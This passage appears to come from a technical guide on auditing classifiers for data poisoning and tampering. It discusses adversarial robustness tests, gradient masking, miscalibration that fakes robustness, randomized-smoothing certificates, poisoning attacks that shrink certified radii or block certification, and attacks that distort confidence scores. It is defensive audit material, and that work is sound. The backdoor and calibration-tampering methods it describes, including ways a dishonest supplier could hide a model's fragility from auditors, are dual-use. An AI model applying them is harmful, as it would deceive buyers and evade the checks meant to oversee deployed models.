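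The figures from He and colleagues indirectly support this. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the smallest change PGD needed to alter the model's prediction averaged 0.94% of the image's largest pixel value before poisoning and 0.50% after. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these averages correspond to at most 2.4/255 and 1.3/255. A test at 8/255 allows much larger changes than either. He and colleagues tested robust accuracy only at 1/255, where the unpoisoned model scored 0.71 under PGD and the poisoned one 0.21. Less than half of that gap comes from the poisoned model's lower clean accuracy, since the unpoisoned model kept 80% of its correct labels under attack and the poisoned one only 28%.

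A change of 1/255 is the smallest that an ordinary image file can store. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not react to differences smaller than the precision of its input, so it is a serious fault if a change of 1/255 makes it mislabel most of the images it had labelled correctly.

An auditor can avoid the floor by testing a range of small perturbation sizes, such as 0.25/255, 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, or by comparing minimum perturbations. For sizes below 1/255, the auditor has to feed numbers straight into the model, because an image file would round the changes away.

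The smallest perturbation size a search tries also sets a floor on the minimum it can report. On TinyImageNet, PGD's average minimum perturbation for ResNet18 fell only from 0.50% to 0.42% after poisoning, although DeepFool's fell by two-thirds. The PGD figures for all three poisoned networks were 0.42% or 0.43%, just above 1/255 (0.39%). The figures would cluster there if the smallest size tried was 1/255, but He and colleagues do not say how fine their search was. The two attacks also measure size differently, PGD by the largest change to any pixel and DeepFool by the perturbation's overall length.

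The auditor then needs reference models to compare the score with. On SVHN, unpoisoned VGG16 had a DeepFool score of 5.39 and unpoisoned ResNet18 had a score of 2.57. This roughly twofold difference between designs was as large as the effect of poisoning ResNet18, which roughly halved its score. The reference models should therefore have the same design as the delivered model. The auditor should use several of them, because the random seed alone can change robustness a great deal.

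An auditor also cannot identify the attack from a low score. In the same study, four backdoors lowered VGG16's DeepFool score on CIFAR-10 from 1.19 to between 0.64 and 0.92. He and colleagues conclude that backdoors do not make a model more vulnerable, but their figures show a moderate drop in robustness. An auditor who found a score of 0.7 could not tell whether it came from a backdoor or from partial deferred poisoning.

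### What random noise can and cannot reveal

Noise tests are easier to run because they need only labels. The auditor adds random noise to the test images and measures accuracy again. With Gaussian noise, the unpoisoned VGG16 on CIFAR-10 scored 0.80 and the poisoned one 0.45. Three other kinds of noise gave similar results, including ones that imitate low light and scattering in the atmosphere. Under Gaussian noise, the unpoisoned ResNet18 scored 0.60 and the poisoned one 0.41, while the unpoisoned ResNet50 scored 0.63 and the poisoned one 0.37.

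These results support the claim that a poisoned model can fail without an attacker present. The Gaussian noise was not slight, since the unpoisoned ResNet18 lost 21 points under it, but He and colleagues do not report how strong the noise was, so a buyer can't reuse the figures as pass marks. The experiments also did not include photographs taken in fog or rain, the conditions He and colleagues warn about. A hospital would learn more by testing with repeated scans, or with noise matched to its own scanners.

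Passing a noise test is weak evidence that a model will withstand an attack. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, but an attacker can choose changes that all push the model's score the same way. For a linear model with n equally important inputs, shifting each input by ε in the worst direction moves the score √n times as far as shifting each in a random direction typically would. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the ratio is about 55. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise also gave little protection. A network trained this way still mislabelled at least 86% of images altered by FGSM, while training on FGSM images cut the error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

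### When the search fails and the model passes

A fragile model can pass an attack test because of gradient masking, which means its gradients give the attack no useful direction to search. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Several defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy under perturbations of about 8/255.

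If masking comes from a processing step with no usable gradient, the auditor can substitute a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. If it comes from randomness, the auditor can average the gradient over many random draws. If it comes from a long chain of computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes, the auditor can rewrite the calculation to remove the chain. These remedies all require the supplier to disclose every step between the raw image and the label.

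Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) looks for them in a model trained for robustness and finds none, so its figures are an example of a sound result.

| Warning sign | Result for the sound model |
|---|---|
| One step works better than many | Accuracy 76.31% after one step, 43.65% after 20 |
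| An attack without the model's gradients beats one that uses them | 59.17% with changes computed on another model, 43.65% with its own gradients |
| Accuracy stays above zero when the change has no limit | 0% |
| Random sampling finds errors that the attack missed | No errors among 100 random points per image |
| Larger changes do not lower accuracy | 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at 8, 16, 32 and 64 divided by 255 |

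The random sampling was light compared with the 100,000 or more points that Athalye and colleagues suggest. Passing all five checks does not prove that an evaluation is good either. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences whose robustness earlier tests had overstated, even though none of the signs appeared clearly. In those models, one part of the loss dominated the gradient and led the attack in a poor direction.

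In the AAAI results of He and colleagues, the first warning sign appears in every comparison at 1/255, where FGSM left a lower accuracy than PGD. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned VGG16's accuracy was 0.14 under FGSM and 0.21 under PGD, and the unpoisoned one's was 0.65 and 0.71. FGSM is PGD with one full-sized step, so a well-tuned PGD should lower accuracy at least as much. The pattern also appears in the unpoisoned models, so poor PGD settings are a likelier cause than masking by the poison. He and colleagues do not give the number of PGD steps.

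The true robust accuracies of both poisoned and unpoisoned models are therefore probably lower than the PGD figures. The gap between poisoned and unpoisoned models looks more reliable, because it also appears under FGSM and a third attack, CW. Neither version of the paper includes AutoAttack, which would be the obvious next test.

### Extreme confidence can hide fragility

The search can also fail because the model is too confident. When the probability of the correct label is almost 1, the gradient of the usual loss is almost zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero. In the two-feature example, multiplying c by eight raises the score to about 17.6. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the confidence then rounds to 1, and a gradient computed from it is zero. FGSM then leaves the input unchanged and model B passes, although its decision boundary is still only 0.01 away.

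Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect on text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They divided the model's raw scores by a very small number, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This pushed confidence close to 100% without changing any predicted label. On a dataset of film reviews, accuracy appeared to rise from 17.82% to 54.35% under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, and from 20.11% to 65.60% under DeepWordBug, which alters letters. Accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%, and the model was no more robust than before.

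Developers can accidentally make a model look more robust than it is. One training method designed to improve robustness made the classifier almost 100% confident, and its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 56.54%. After Raina and colleagues corrected the confidence, accuracy under the attack fell to 18.36%, about the same as for ordinary training. A dishonest supplier could do the same deliberately to hide a model's fragility, though the overconfidence would show up in the ECE.

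The remedy is to choose a temperature that makes the probabilities fit the labels of a reference set, attack the rescaled model, and test the original on the altered inputs. Rescaling does not change the predicted labels, so any input that fools one model also fools the other. For the overconfident film-review classifier, this brought accuracy under TextFooler back to 17.82%.

The correction worked less well on a model with artificially low confidence. Accuracy under DeepWordBug was 32.18% before the correction and 31.52% after. Raina and colleagues had to search directly for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage, and accuracy then fell to 21.98%. They recommend that every robustness evaluation include at least the simpler correction.

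For images, AutoAttack has a partial safeguard. One of its two PGD runs uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to be unaffected by rescaling:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_other) / (z_first − z_third)

The z values are the model's raw scores, y is the correct label, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive number therefore leaves the result unchanged. A classifier that chooses only between "normal" and "suspicious" has no third score, so this loss can't be used on it. An auditor can instead rescale the scores and attack the difference between them. If the supplier returns only rounded probabilities, an overconfident model may report exactly 1 for every image, and the auditor then has to use attacks that need only the predicted labels.

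### Adversarial training as a defence

A supplier who suspects poisoned data could train the model to resist attacks. In adversarial training, each step runs PGD against the unfinished model, then trains the model on the altered images with their correct labels. He et al. tested this and several alternatives on poisoned CIFAR-10 data with ResNet18.

| Training | Clean accuracy | DeepFool score |
|---|---|---|
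| Ordinary, unpoisoned data | 0.81 | 1.24 |
| Ordinary, poisoned data | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| TRADES, another form of adversarial training | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Smoothing, which trains on noisy images | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| SAM, which flattens the loss with respect to weights | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Penalty on curvature with respect to pixels | 0.71 | 1.54 |

Adversarial training recovered a little under half of the lost DeepFool score. In the longer version of the paper, it recovered about 71% on VGG16 and 55% on ResNet50. SAM hardly helped, probably because it reduces curvature with respect to the model's weights, while the attack raises curvature with respect to the image.

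The penalty that He and colleagues designed against their own attack gave the best robustness, but on ResNet18 it left clean accuracy 10 points below the unpoisoned model's. On VGG16 it raised the poisoned model's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.80.

He and colleagues compare the defended models only with an ordinary model trained on unpoisoned data. Adversarial training normally makes a model much more robust than ordinary training does, so a fair comparison would apply the same defence to unpoisoned images. Because that comparison is missing, the table may understate the poison's lasting damage. A supplier who routinely uses adversarial training could deliver a poisoned model that looks about as robust as an ordinary one, and the buyer would detect the loss only by comparing it with reference models trained in the same way.

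## Comparing certified radii class by class

A certified radius is a distance around an input within which the predicted label is guaranteed not to change. An attack test cannot give that guarantee. For large networks, the radius is usually computed by randomized smoothing, which needs only the labels the model predicts. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the most widely used formula.

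### How votes on noisy copies become a guarantee

The auditor first runs 100 noisy copies of an image through the model, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and notes the most frequent label. The auditor then runs 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many receive that label. The count gives pA, a lower bound on the label's true share of the votes that holds with 99.9% confidence, and pB, an upper bound on the share of any other label. The certified radius is

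R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Cohen and colleagues set pB to 1 − pA, which shortens the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). If pA is one half or less, the method makes no prediction. With σ = 0.25 and 90,000 votes out of 100,000, pA is about 0.897 and the radius is about 0.32.

The radius refers to a perturbation's overall length, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 0.22, so no attack of that size can change a prediction certified at a radius of 0.32.

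The formula comes from a worst case. Moving an image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The vote shares don't determine where in the cloud the other labels lie, and at worst those labels all lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the move. The winning label's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

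A linear model has a flat boundary, so smoothing recovers an input's true distance from the boundary, up to sampling error. For the two screening models that gave identical answers on every available image, 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.25 would certify a radius of roughly 0.9 for model A and 0.007 for model B. With 1,000 copies, model B's lower bound would usually drop below one half, so the auditor would get no radius.

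The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, which returns the majority label over many noisy copies of the input. The delivered model on its own can still change its label within the radius, so a buyer who wants the protection has to deploy the majority vote too.

### Why the number of copies matters

Even when all n votes agree, the best lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 votes that is 0.99993, which at σ = 0.25 certifies a radius of about 0.95. For 1,000 votes it is 0.9931, and the radius is about 0.62. An auditor who compares a radius from 1,000 votes with a supplier's figure from 100,000 could therefore report a loss of robustness that does not exist.

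The number of copies can even change which model looks better. Researchers often summarise a model by its average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over a test set, counting wrong or withheld predictions as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compare two imaginary classifiers on a test set with two equally common classes. One always gives the same label, so it is wrong half the time. The other labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly. With σ = 1, their ACRs are:

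| Noisy copies per image | Always the same label | 90% of votes correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 copies the useless classifier stays ahead for good.

The version of the formula also matters. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the short form certifies nothing when the top label has less than half the votes, while the full form still can. With pA = 0.45, pB = 0.30 and σ = 0.25, the full form gives a radius of 0.05. An auditor should fix σ, the number of copies, the confidence level and the formula before looking at either model.

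### An attack on the certified radius of one class

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, showed that altered training images can shrink these radii. Their starting point was a failure of ordinary poisoning. Images designed to make a normally trained network misclassify ships cut its accuracy on that CIFAR-10 class from 92.7% to 0.4%. When the supplier trained on noisy images instead, as smoothing requires, accuracy on ships barely moved (88.8% to 88.4%). Mehra and colleagues therefore built the supplier's noise-based training into the attack:

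minimise ACR(θ*) over the altered images u, with |u − x| ≤ ε for every pixel,
where θ* = the weights θ that minimise L(clean images and u; θ)

The first line is the attacker's choice of altered images, judged by the ACR of the trained model on one target class. The second line is the supplier's training, with L as its loss. Changing the images changes the final weights, so the attacker has to estimate how. Vote counts do not change smoothly, so the attack replaces them with the model's average probabilities. It also restarts the training from time to time so that the altered images work against more than one set of starting weights.

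In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker altered the training images of ships by at most 0.03 per pixel, or about 8/255, and left their labels correct. The supplier then trained a model from scratch by one of three methods. Gaussian augmentation trains on noisy images, SmoothAdv also adds adversarial perturbations, and MACER directly optimizes for larger certified radii. The table gives averages over five training runs at σ = 0.25, measured on 500 unaltered test images of ships. Certified accuracy here means the share of these images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius above zero. The last column is ACR divided by that share, which gives the average radius among those correctly labeled images.

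| Training method | ACR, unpoisoned → poisoned | Certified accuracy | Average radius where correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.521 → 0.059 | 85.8% → 26.8% | 0.61 → 0.22 |
| MACER | 0.593 → 0.379 | 83.8% → 72.4% | 0.71 → 0.52 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.504 → 0.271 | 78.8% → 55.8% | 0.64 → 0.49 |

The last column shows that the attack caused misclassifications and also reduced the certified radii of ships the model still classified correctly. Under MACER, the smaller radii account for most of the fall in ACR.

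Mehra and colleagues also attacked the smoothed classifier with PGD, which searches step by step for damaging changes to an image. After poisoning, the average perturbation needed to fool the Gaussian-augmented model fell from 1.75 to 0.13, so the decision boundary had actually moved closer to the ships. Their analysis of a one-dimensional linear model suggests how this happens. The attacker pushes the target class's training examples away from the other class, and the learned boundary moves the same way by half that distance. The test images don't move, so they end up nearer to the boundary.

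Two of their other results make the attack look less dramatic. On handwritten digits, SmoothAdv lost only 25–27% of its ACR on the target class. When they faintly overlaid other pictures on the ships instead of optimising the changes, MACER's ACR still fell to 0.486, half the drop in the table. Careless image processing could therefore have a similar but smaller effect.

An outsider would find it hard to alter every image of a class. In a smaller test, Mehra and colleagues altered 500 bird images (1% of the dataset) by up to 0.06 per pixel to reduce the certified radius of one chosen test image. Across five targets, the average radius fell from 0.63 to 0.26. Comparing classes would probably miss this attack, since it affects one image that the auditor is unlikely to have.

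Later researchers seem to have studied related problems more than they have repeated this experiment, so the figures come from one group. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) apply smoothing to the training data. They add noise to every training image, clean it with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) and train a classifier on the result. A vote over many such classifiers guarantees that a small enough change to the training data cannot alter a given prediction. The cleaning cut the success rates of seven other attacks to between 0% and 16%.

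Hong and colleagues did not test their method against the attack on certified radii, and their guarantee would not cover it. At σ = 1, even 10,000 unanimous classifiers would certify a total change of only about 3.2 across the whole dataset, while the ship attack may change each of roughly 4,500 images by a length of up to 1.7. The guarantee also covers only the predicted label, which can stay the same under poisoning while its radius shrinks. Earlier smoothing guarantees against poisoned data handled simple random procedures, such as training on random subsets. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) extends smoothing to procedures that combine several kinds of randomness.

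### When class accuracies would have been enough

Mehra and colleagues report results only for the target class. If we assume the other nine classes were unaffected, an average over all ten would show only a tenth of each loss in the target class.

| Training method | Fall in overall ACR | Fall in overall certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.046 | 5.9 points |
| MACER | 0.021 | 1.1 points |
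| SmoothAdv | 0.023 | 2.3 points |

A 500-image test has a margin of about 3.5 points at these accuracies, so only the first fall in accuracy would stand out.

Splitting the results by class makes the poisoning visible in accuracy. Under MACER, accuracy on ships fell by 11.4 points, five times the spread of 2.3 points between unpoisoned training runs. ACR on ships fell by about four times its own spread. For the other two methods, accuracy separated poisoned from unpoisoned models even more clearly than ACR did. An auditor with 500 images per class and several reference models would therefore have caught the typical result of all three attacks from a table of class accuracies, provided those accuracies were computed from the smoothed classifier's labels. Mehra and colleagues do not report the underlying networks' accuracy on images without noise.

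Certified radii help more when test images are scarce. With only 50 test images of ships per model, accuracy under MACER drops by about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. ACR drops by at least 2.3 standard errors, because no radius can exceed 0.95, which limits how much the averages can vary. Accuracy also varied widely across the poisoned MACER runs, with a spread of 9.8 points, so one could have scored close to normal by chance. An attacker who knew that the buyer checked class accuracies could also design the poison to preserve them, which Mehra and colleagues did not attempt.

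### Comparing whole distributions

ACR can also mislead when the auditor computes it for each class, because radii grow very fast as the vote nears unanimity. Sun and colleagues calculate that, at σ = 1, raising the correct share of the votes from 99% to 99.9% adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 76%. A supplier can therefore raise ACR by making the votes on easy images nearly unanimous while neglecting hard images.

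Sun and colleagues deliberately dropped hard images from training and concentrated on the easy ones. At σ = 0.5, this raised the average certified radius (ACR) on CIFAR-10 from 0.562 to 0.760, higher than any earlier method they tested, but the share of images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. They recommend comparing the whole distribution of vote shares, measured with many noisy copies of each image. If one model has more images above every vote share from one half to 1, it is more robust whatever the sample size.

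An auditor can draw this curve for each class, using the share of noisy copies that receive the correct label. This share remains informative below one half, where the certified radius is zero and the average certified radius (ACR) cannot fall further.

An audit must compare each class's certified radii with those of the same class in reference models, because classes differ widely even without poisoning. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, tested a standard smoothed model on CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class. At σ = 0.25, the model certified 60% of all images to a radius of 0.25 but only 32% in the worst class. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) finds high errors for cats and dogs and low errors for cars and ships. A weak result that is normal for cats would therefore be suspicious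 for ships.

The choice of σ can also hide a difference. In another model that Jin and colleagues tested, with σ = 0.5, the worst class had only 2% of its images certified to a radius of 1. Poisoning could hardly lower that figure, so this is the floor effect within a single class. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that radii grow with σ only up to a point and then shrink, because heavy noise makes a class with a narrow region of the input space lose the vote to its neighbours.

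A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits this comparison because it uses the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. However, its standard p-value accounts only for randomness in which images were sampled, so the test would also flag ordinary differences between unpoisoned training runs.

To allow for those differences, the auditor can train 19 reference models by the supplier's stated method. For each of the 20 models, including the delivered one, the auditor compares the model's curve in each class with the average curve of the other 19 and records the largest gap. If the delivered model was trained honestly in the same way, it has only a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest gap. Using the largest gap across classes also avoids the false alarms from running ten separate tests. With five reference models, the chance would be 1 in 6, which is too high to justify accusing a supplier.

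### Models that were never trained on noise

These results all come from models trained for smoothing, unlike most models on the market. Noise at σ = 0.25 makes an image very different from anything an ordinary network saw in training, so the network's votes are spread across classes. Mehra and colleagues report that an ordinarily trained, unpoisoned network had an ACR close to zero on ships, compared with about 0.5 for the same design trained with Gaussian augmentation. A poisoned network's ACR could hardly be lower, so comparing the radii of ordinarily trained networks would not reveal the poisoning.

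The auditor can lower σ until unpoisoned reference models get most of the votes right, but this also lowers the largest radius that can be certified. At σ = 0.05, even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.19, less than the length of a 1/255 shift in every value of a CIFAR-10 image. The auditor can also put a denoising program in front of the model, but the certificate then applies to the two together, and the program may clean up the inputs on which the model is weak. For an ordinary classifier, minimum perturbations are likely to be more informative than certified radii.

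### Poisoning that makes a certifier withhold predictions

Some deployed systems compute a certificate for each prediction and pass uncertified cases to a person or a slower program. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz attacked this arrangement in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (2021). The certifiers they attacked work through the network layer by layer, without random noise, to find limits on each label's score. They certify a prediction if the top label's lower limit exceeds every other label's upper limit.

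The attacker adds a small white square to the corner of some digit images, gives them random labels and adds them to the training data at a rate of 1%. The model cannot learn a stable answer for images with the square, so its scores for the different digits end up close together and the certifier cannot certify the prediction. An ordinarily trained network kept its accuracy of about 98% on normal images, and the share it could certify against changes of up to 0.02 per pixel fell only slightly, from 87.5% to 86.6%. On images with the square, that share fell from 88.3% to 15.6%, so a reviewer expecting 13 uncertified images in every 100 would receive 84.

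This version also ruined accuracy on images with the square. An attacker who controls the training itself can avoid that loss of accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues trained a model that labelled 98.6% of such images correctly, but none of its predictions on them could be certified for changes of up to 0.05. It certified 94.1% of normal images, compared with 94.8% for an untouched model. Comparing radii class by class would reveal the attack only if the test images contained the square. The data poisoning was easier to notice on traffic signs, where certified shares on normal images fell by up to 8 points for two of the three training methods.

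Neural Cleanse, a standard backdoor detector, did not detect the trigger. It searches for a small pattern that sends every image to one label, and this trigger has no target label. Removing the least active 75% of neurons in one layer raised the share of images with the square that were certified to only 38%.

Their results also show why a certified share should count only correct predictions. With one training method, the poisoned networks correctly labelled an average of 8.8% of images with the square. Yet 93.6% of the predictions were certified at the largest perturbation size, so most of the certificates guaranteed a wrong answer.

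Lorenz and colleagues expect that similar backdoors would work against randomized smoothing but did not test this. An attacker can make smoothing withhold a prediction without any poisoning by altering the input until the vote is nearly tied. Smoothing also withholds some predictions on ordinary images. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet test, the share fell from 12% with 100 noisy copies of each image to 1% with 10,000. A contract that limits withheld predictions therefore has to state the number of copies too.

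## Checking whether confidence matches correctness

Many systems use the model's own confidence, not a certificate, to decide which cases a person should review. Accuracy and robustness tests can both miss tampering with that confidence. Testing calibration takes little extra work because the auditor can reuse the labelled images from the accuracy test.

### Measuring the gap

The auditor sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, then compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right. The table shows invented results for 1,000 predictions by a classifier with two possible labels.

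| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 60% | +5 points |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| 70–80% | 100 | 75% | 73% | −2 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 80% | −5 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 97% | 91% | −6 |

ECE weights the size of each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. The table gives 0.1×5 + 0.1×0 + 0.1×2 + 0.2×5 + 0.5×6 = 4.7 points, or an ECE of 4.7%.

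Signed ECE keeps the sign of each gap, which gives −3.7% here. It equals overall accuracy (81.3%) minus average confidence (85.0%), so the choice of bins does not affect it. A negative value means the model is overconfident on average. Because positive and negative gaps cancel, a model can have a signed ECE of zero and still be badly calibrated. The worst-bin error is the largest gap in any bin, 6 points in this table.

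Two other measures need no bins:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c (pᵢ_c − yᵢ_c)²

Log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln(probability the model gave to the correct label of item i)

In the Brier score, pᵢ_c is the probability that item i has label c, and yᵢ_c is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. A two-label classifier that is 99% confident and right has a Brier score of 0.0002 and a log loss of 0.01. If it is wrong, the scores are 1.96 and 4.6. At 99.9% confidence, a wrong answer scores 2.00 and 6.9, so log loss keeps growing as confidence in wrong answers rises. Both measures get worse when a model makes more errors, even if its calibration is perfect. They are most informative when two models give the same labels, because any difference in score then comes from the probabilities.

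### How many labelled items the test needs

Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have a measured ECE above zero, because accuracy in each bin varies by chance and ECE counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as positive. Suppose the model's predictions fall evenly into ten bins between 50% and 100%. With 500 test items, chance alone produces an ECE of about 4.4% on average, and with 10,000 items about 1%. A supplier who reports 1% and a buyer who gets 4% on a smaller test set may therefore both have measured the same model correctly.

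Using fewer bins reduces this chance error but can hide real faults. For example, in a bin from 80% to 100%, half the predictions might have 82% confidence and 92% accuracy, and the other half 98% confidence and 88% accuracy. Each half is off by 10 points, but the whole bin averages 90% confidence and 90% accuracy, so its gap is zero.

An auditor can estimate the chance error by simulation. The auditor randomly marks each prediction right or wrong, using the model's confidence score as the probability that it is right, then recalculates ECE and repeats the process many times. If the measured ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated values, chance is an unlikely explanation. R-universe, an online collection of R packages, lists one that computes bias-corrected calibration errors, confidence intervals and a formal test of calibration.

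For a signed gap, the sample size follows from a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap g, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs about 7.85 × a(1 − a)/g² items, where a is the accuracy. At 90% accuracy, that gives:

| Gap between confidence and accuracy | Labelled items needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 70 |
| 5 points | about 280 |
| 2 points | about 1,800 |
| 1 point | about 7,100 |

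The same numbers apply to a single bin or a single group of people. An auditor needs about 70 members of a group to detect a 10-point gap in it. If the group makes up 1% of cases, random sampling would take about 7,000 cases to find that many, so it is less work to look for them deliberately.

### An attack through the training temperature

The Temperature Scaling Attack by Lee and colleagues is a form of update poisoning, and it produces gaps large enough to find with a small test. A classifier turns its raw scores z into probabilities by this formula, normally with the temperature τ set to 1:

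probability of label c = exp(z_c/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ)

The attacker trains its copy of the model at a different temperature, but users run the finished model at τ = 1. Suppose the attacker chooses τ = 5 and a two-label model scores the right label 5 points above the wrong one. During training, that lead counts as only 1, which gives a probability of 73%, so training keeps increasing it. Users would see 99.3% for the same lead. At τ = 0.2, a lead of 1 counts as 5 during training, which leaves little to correct, but users would see only 73%.

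Changing the temperature τ scales the training steps by roughly 1/τ, which could expose the attacker. The attacker therefore multiplies its learning rate, which controls step size, by τ. On CIFAR-10, the resulting updates pointed in almost the same direction as honest ones, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 (1 means an identical direction). Attackers who flipped labels or added noise to their updates scored 0.31 at most, so a server that looks for unusual updates would catch them much more easily.

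In the main experiments, 13 of 50 participants were attackers, and the server picked five participants at random in each of 100 rounds. The CIFAR-10 results are averages over five runs.

| Attackers' temperature | Accuracy | ECE | Signed ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no attack) | 68.6% | 1.6% | −0.8% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 68.6% | 6.0% | −6.0% | 0.92 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 13.5% | −13.4% | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 68.3% | 7.7% | +7.7% | 0.93 |

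At a temperature of 5, accuracy fell by about as much as it varied between runs, while ECE rose almost ninefold. About 100 labelled images would usually be enough to detect a signed gap of 13.4 points, according to the sample-size formula. The Brier score rose only from 0.43 to 0.47, so an auditor who used it alone could easily overlook the change. The attack grew stronger with more attackers, and when they made up 40% of participants, signed ECE moved by 18 to 19 points in either direction. Temperatures above about 10 noticeably reduced accuracy, which limits how high an attacker can set the temperature without being detected.

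However, a fixed limit on ECE would not reliably catch the attack, because the poisoned model can have a lower ECE than an honestly trained one. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the honestly trained model was already overconfident, with an ECE of 15.6%. Attackers who trained at a temperature of 0.25 produced a model with an ECE of 7.9%. Its confidence scores were more accurate on average, so the change may not harm anyone, but it shows why an auditor looking for tampering needs reference models.

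The classifiers in these experiments were also weak. The unpoisoned models reached 69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36% on CIFAR-100, far below what well-trained networks achieve, so it is unclear how large the effect would be on a model good enough to sell.

### What happened to a review threshold

Lee and colleagues also trained a heart rhythm classifier on the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, a standard collection of heart recordings. They assumed that a clinician would check every prediction with confidence below 90%. Without an attack, 250 wrong predictions had confidence of at least 90% and went unchecked. When attackers trained the model at a temperature of 5, that number rose to 1,812. Training at a temperature of 0.2 instead created unnecessary work for the clinician, raising the number of correct predictions sent for checking from 1,647 to 8,465.

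Lee and colleagues write that accuracy stayed largely the same in their case studies but give no accuracy figures for this one. If the attacked model made more errors overall, that would explain part of the rise from 250 to 1,812.

In a third test, an object detector for driving scenes kept each possible object only if its probability passed a cut-off. With the same cut-off, a temperature of 0.2 filled the image with false detections, while a temperature of 5 could leave almost no detections. Distorted confidence causes ordinary mistakes when software uses confidence to make decisions, as it did here.

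### What recalibration repaired

The server's defences did not stop the attack. FLTrust, which gives less weight to updates that disagree with one computed from trusted data, kept accuracy fairly high and reduced overconfidence, but it left the model strongly underconfident when attackers used low temperatures. Two other defences, FoolsGold and MultiKrum, lowered accuracy to below about 50%, and the attack still shifted calibration.

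Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence scores after training. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which Raina and colleagues used on overconfident text classifiers. In the earlier screening example, where someone had tripled the model's weights, dividing the scores by three would restore perfect calibration. Lee and colleagues tried temperature scaling on the poisoned models with 10 to 500 labelled items. It worked better than the other methods they tried but did not consistently restore the calibration of an unpoisoned model.

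The other methods were Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores; isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases; and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. They helped little, and in several cases signed ECE got worse as the number of labelled items grew.

This is surprising, because 500 representative images should let histogram binning bring average confidence to within about 4 points of accuracy, whatever scores the model started with. The calibration images may have differed from the test images, or the methods may have worked less well when extended from two labels to many. Lee and colleagues do not investigate the cause. Their result is therefore weak evidence that recalibration would fail for a buyer with good data of its own. Such a buyer should still measure calibration before recalibrating, because recalibration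 would remove the evidence of tampering.

More basically, temperature scaling applies the same adjustment to every input, so it can't correct the model's confidence on one group without distorting its confidence on the others. A dishonest supplier can exploit this by tampering with the model's confidence on only one group.

### A supplier that targets one group

Rabanser and colleagues call their version of this attack Mirage. It is a case of owner manipulation, and it produces the kind of model that their dishonest lender would use. The supplier first trains and calibrates an ordinary model, then trains it further with two different losses. For people outside the targeted group, it uses the ordinary loss. For people inside the group, it penalises any difference between the model's probabilities and these targets:

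correct label: ε + (1 − ε)/C
each other label: (1 − ε)/C

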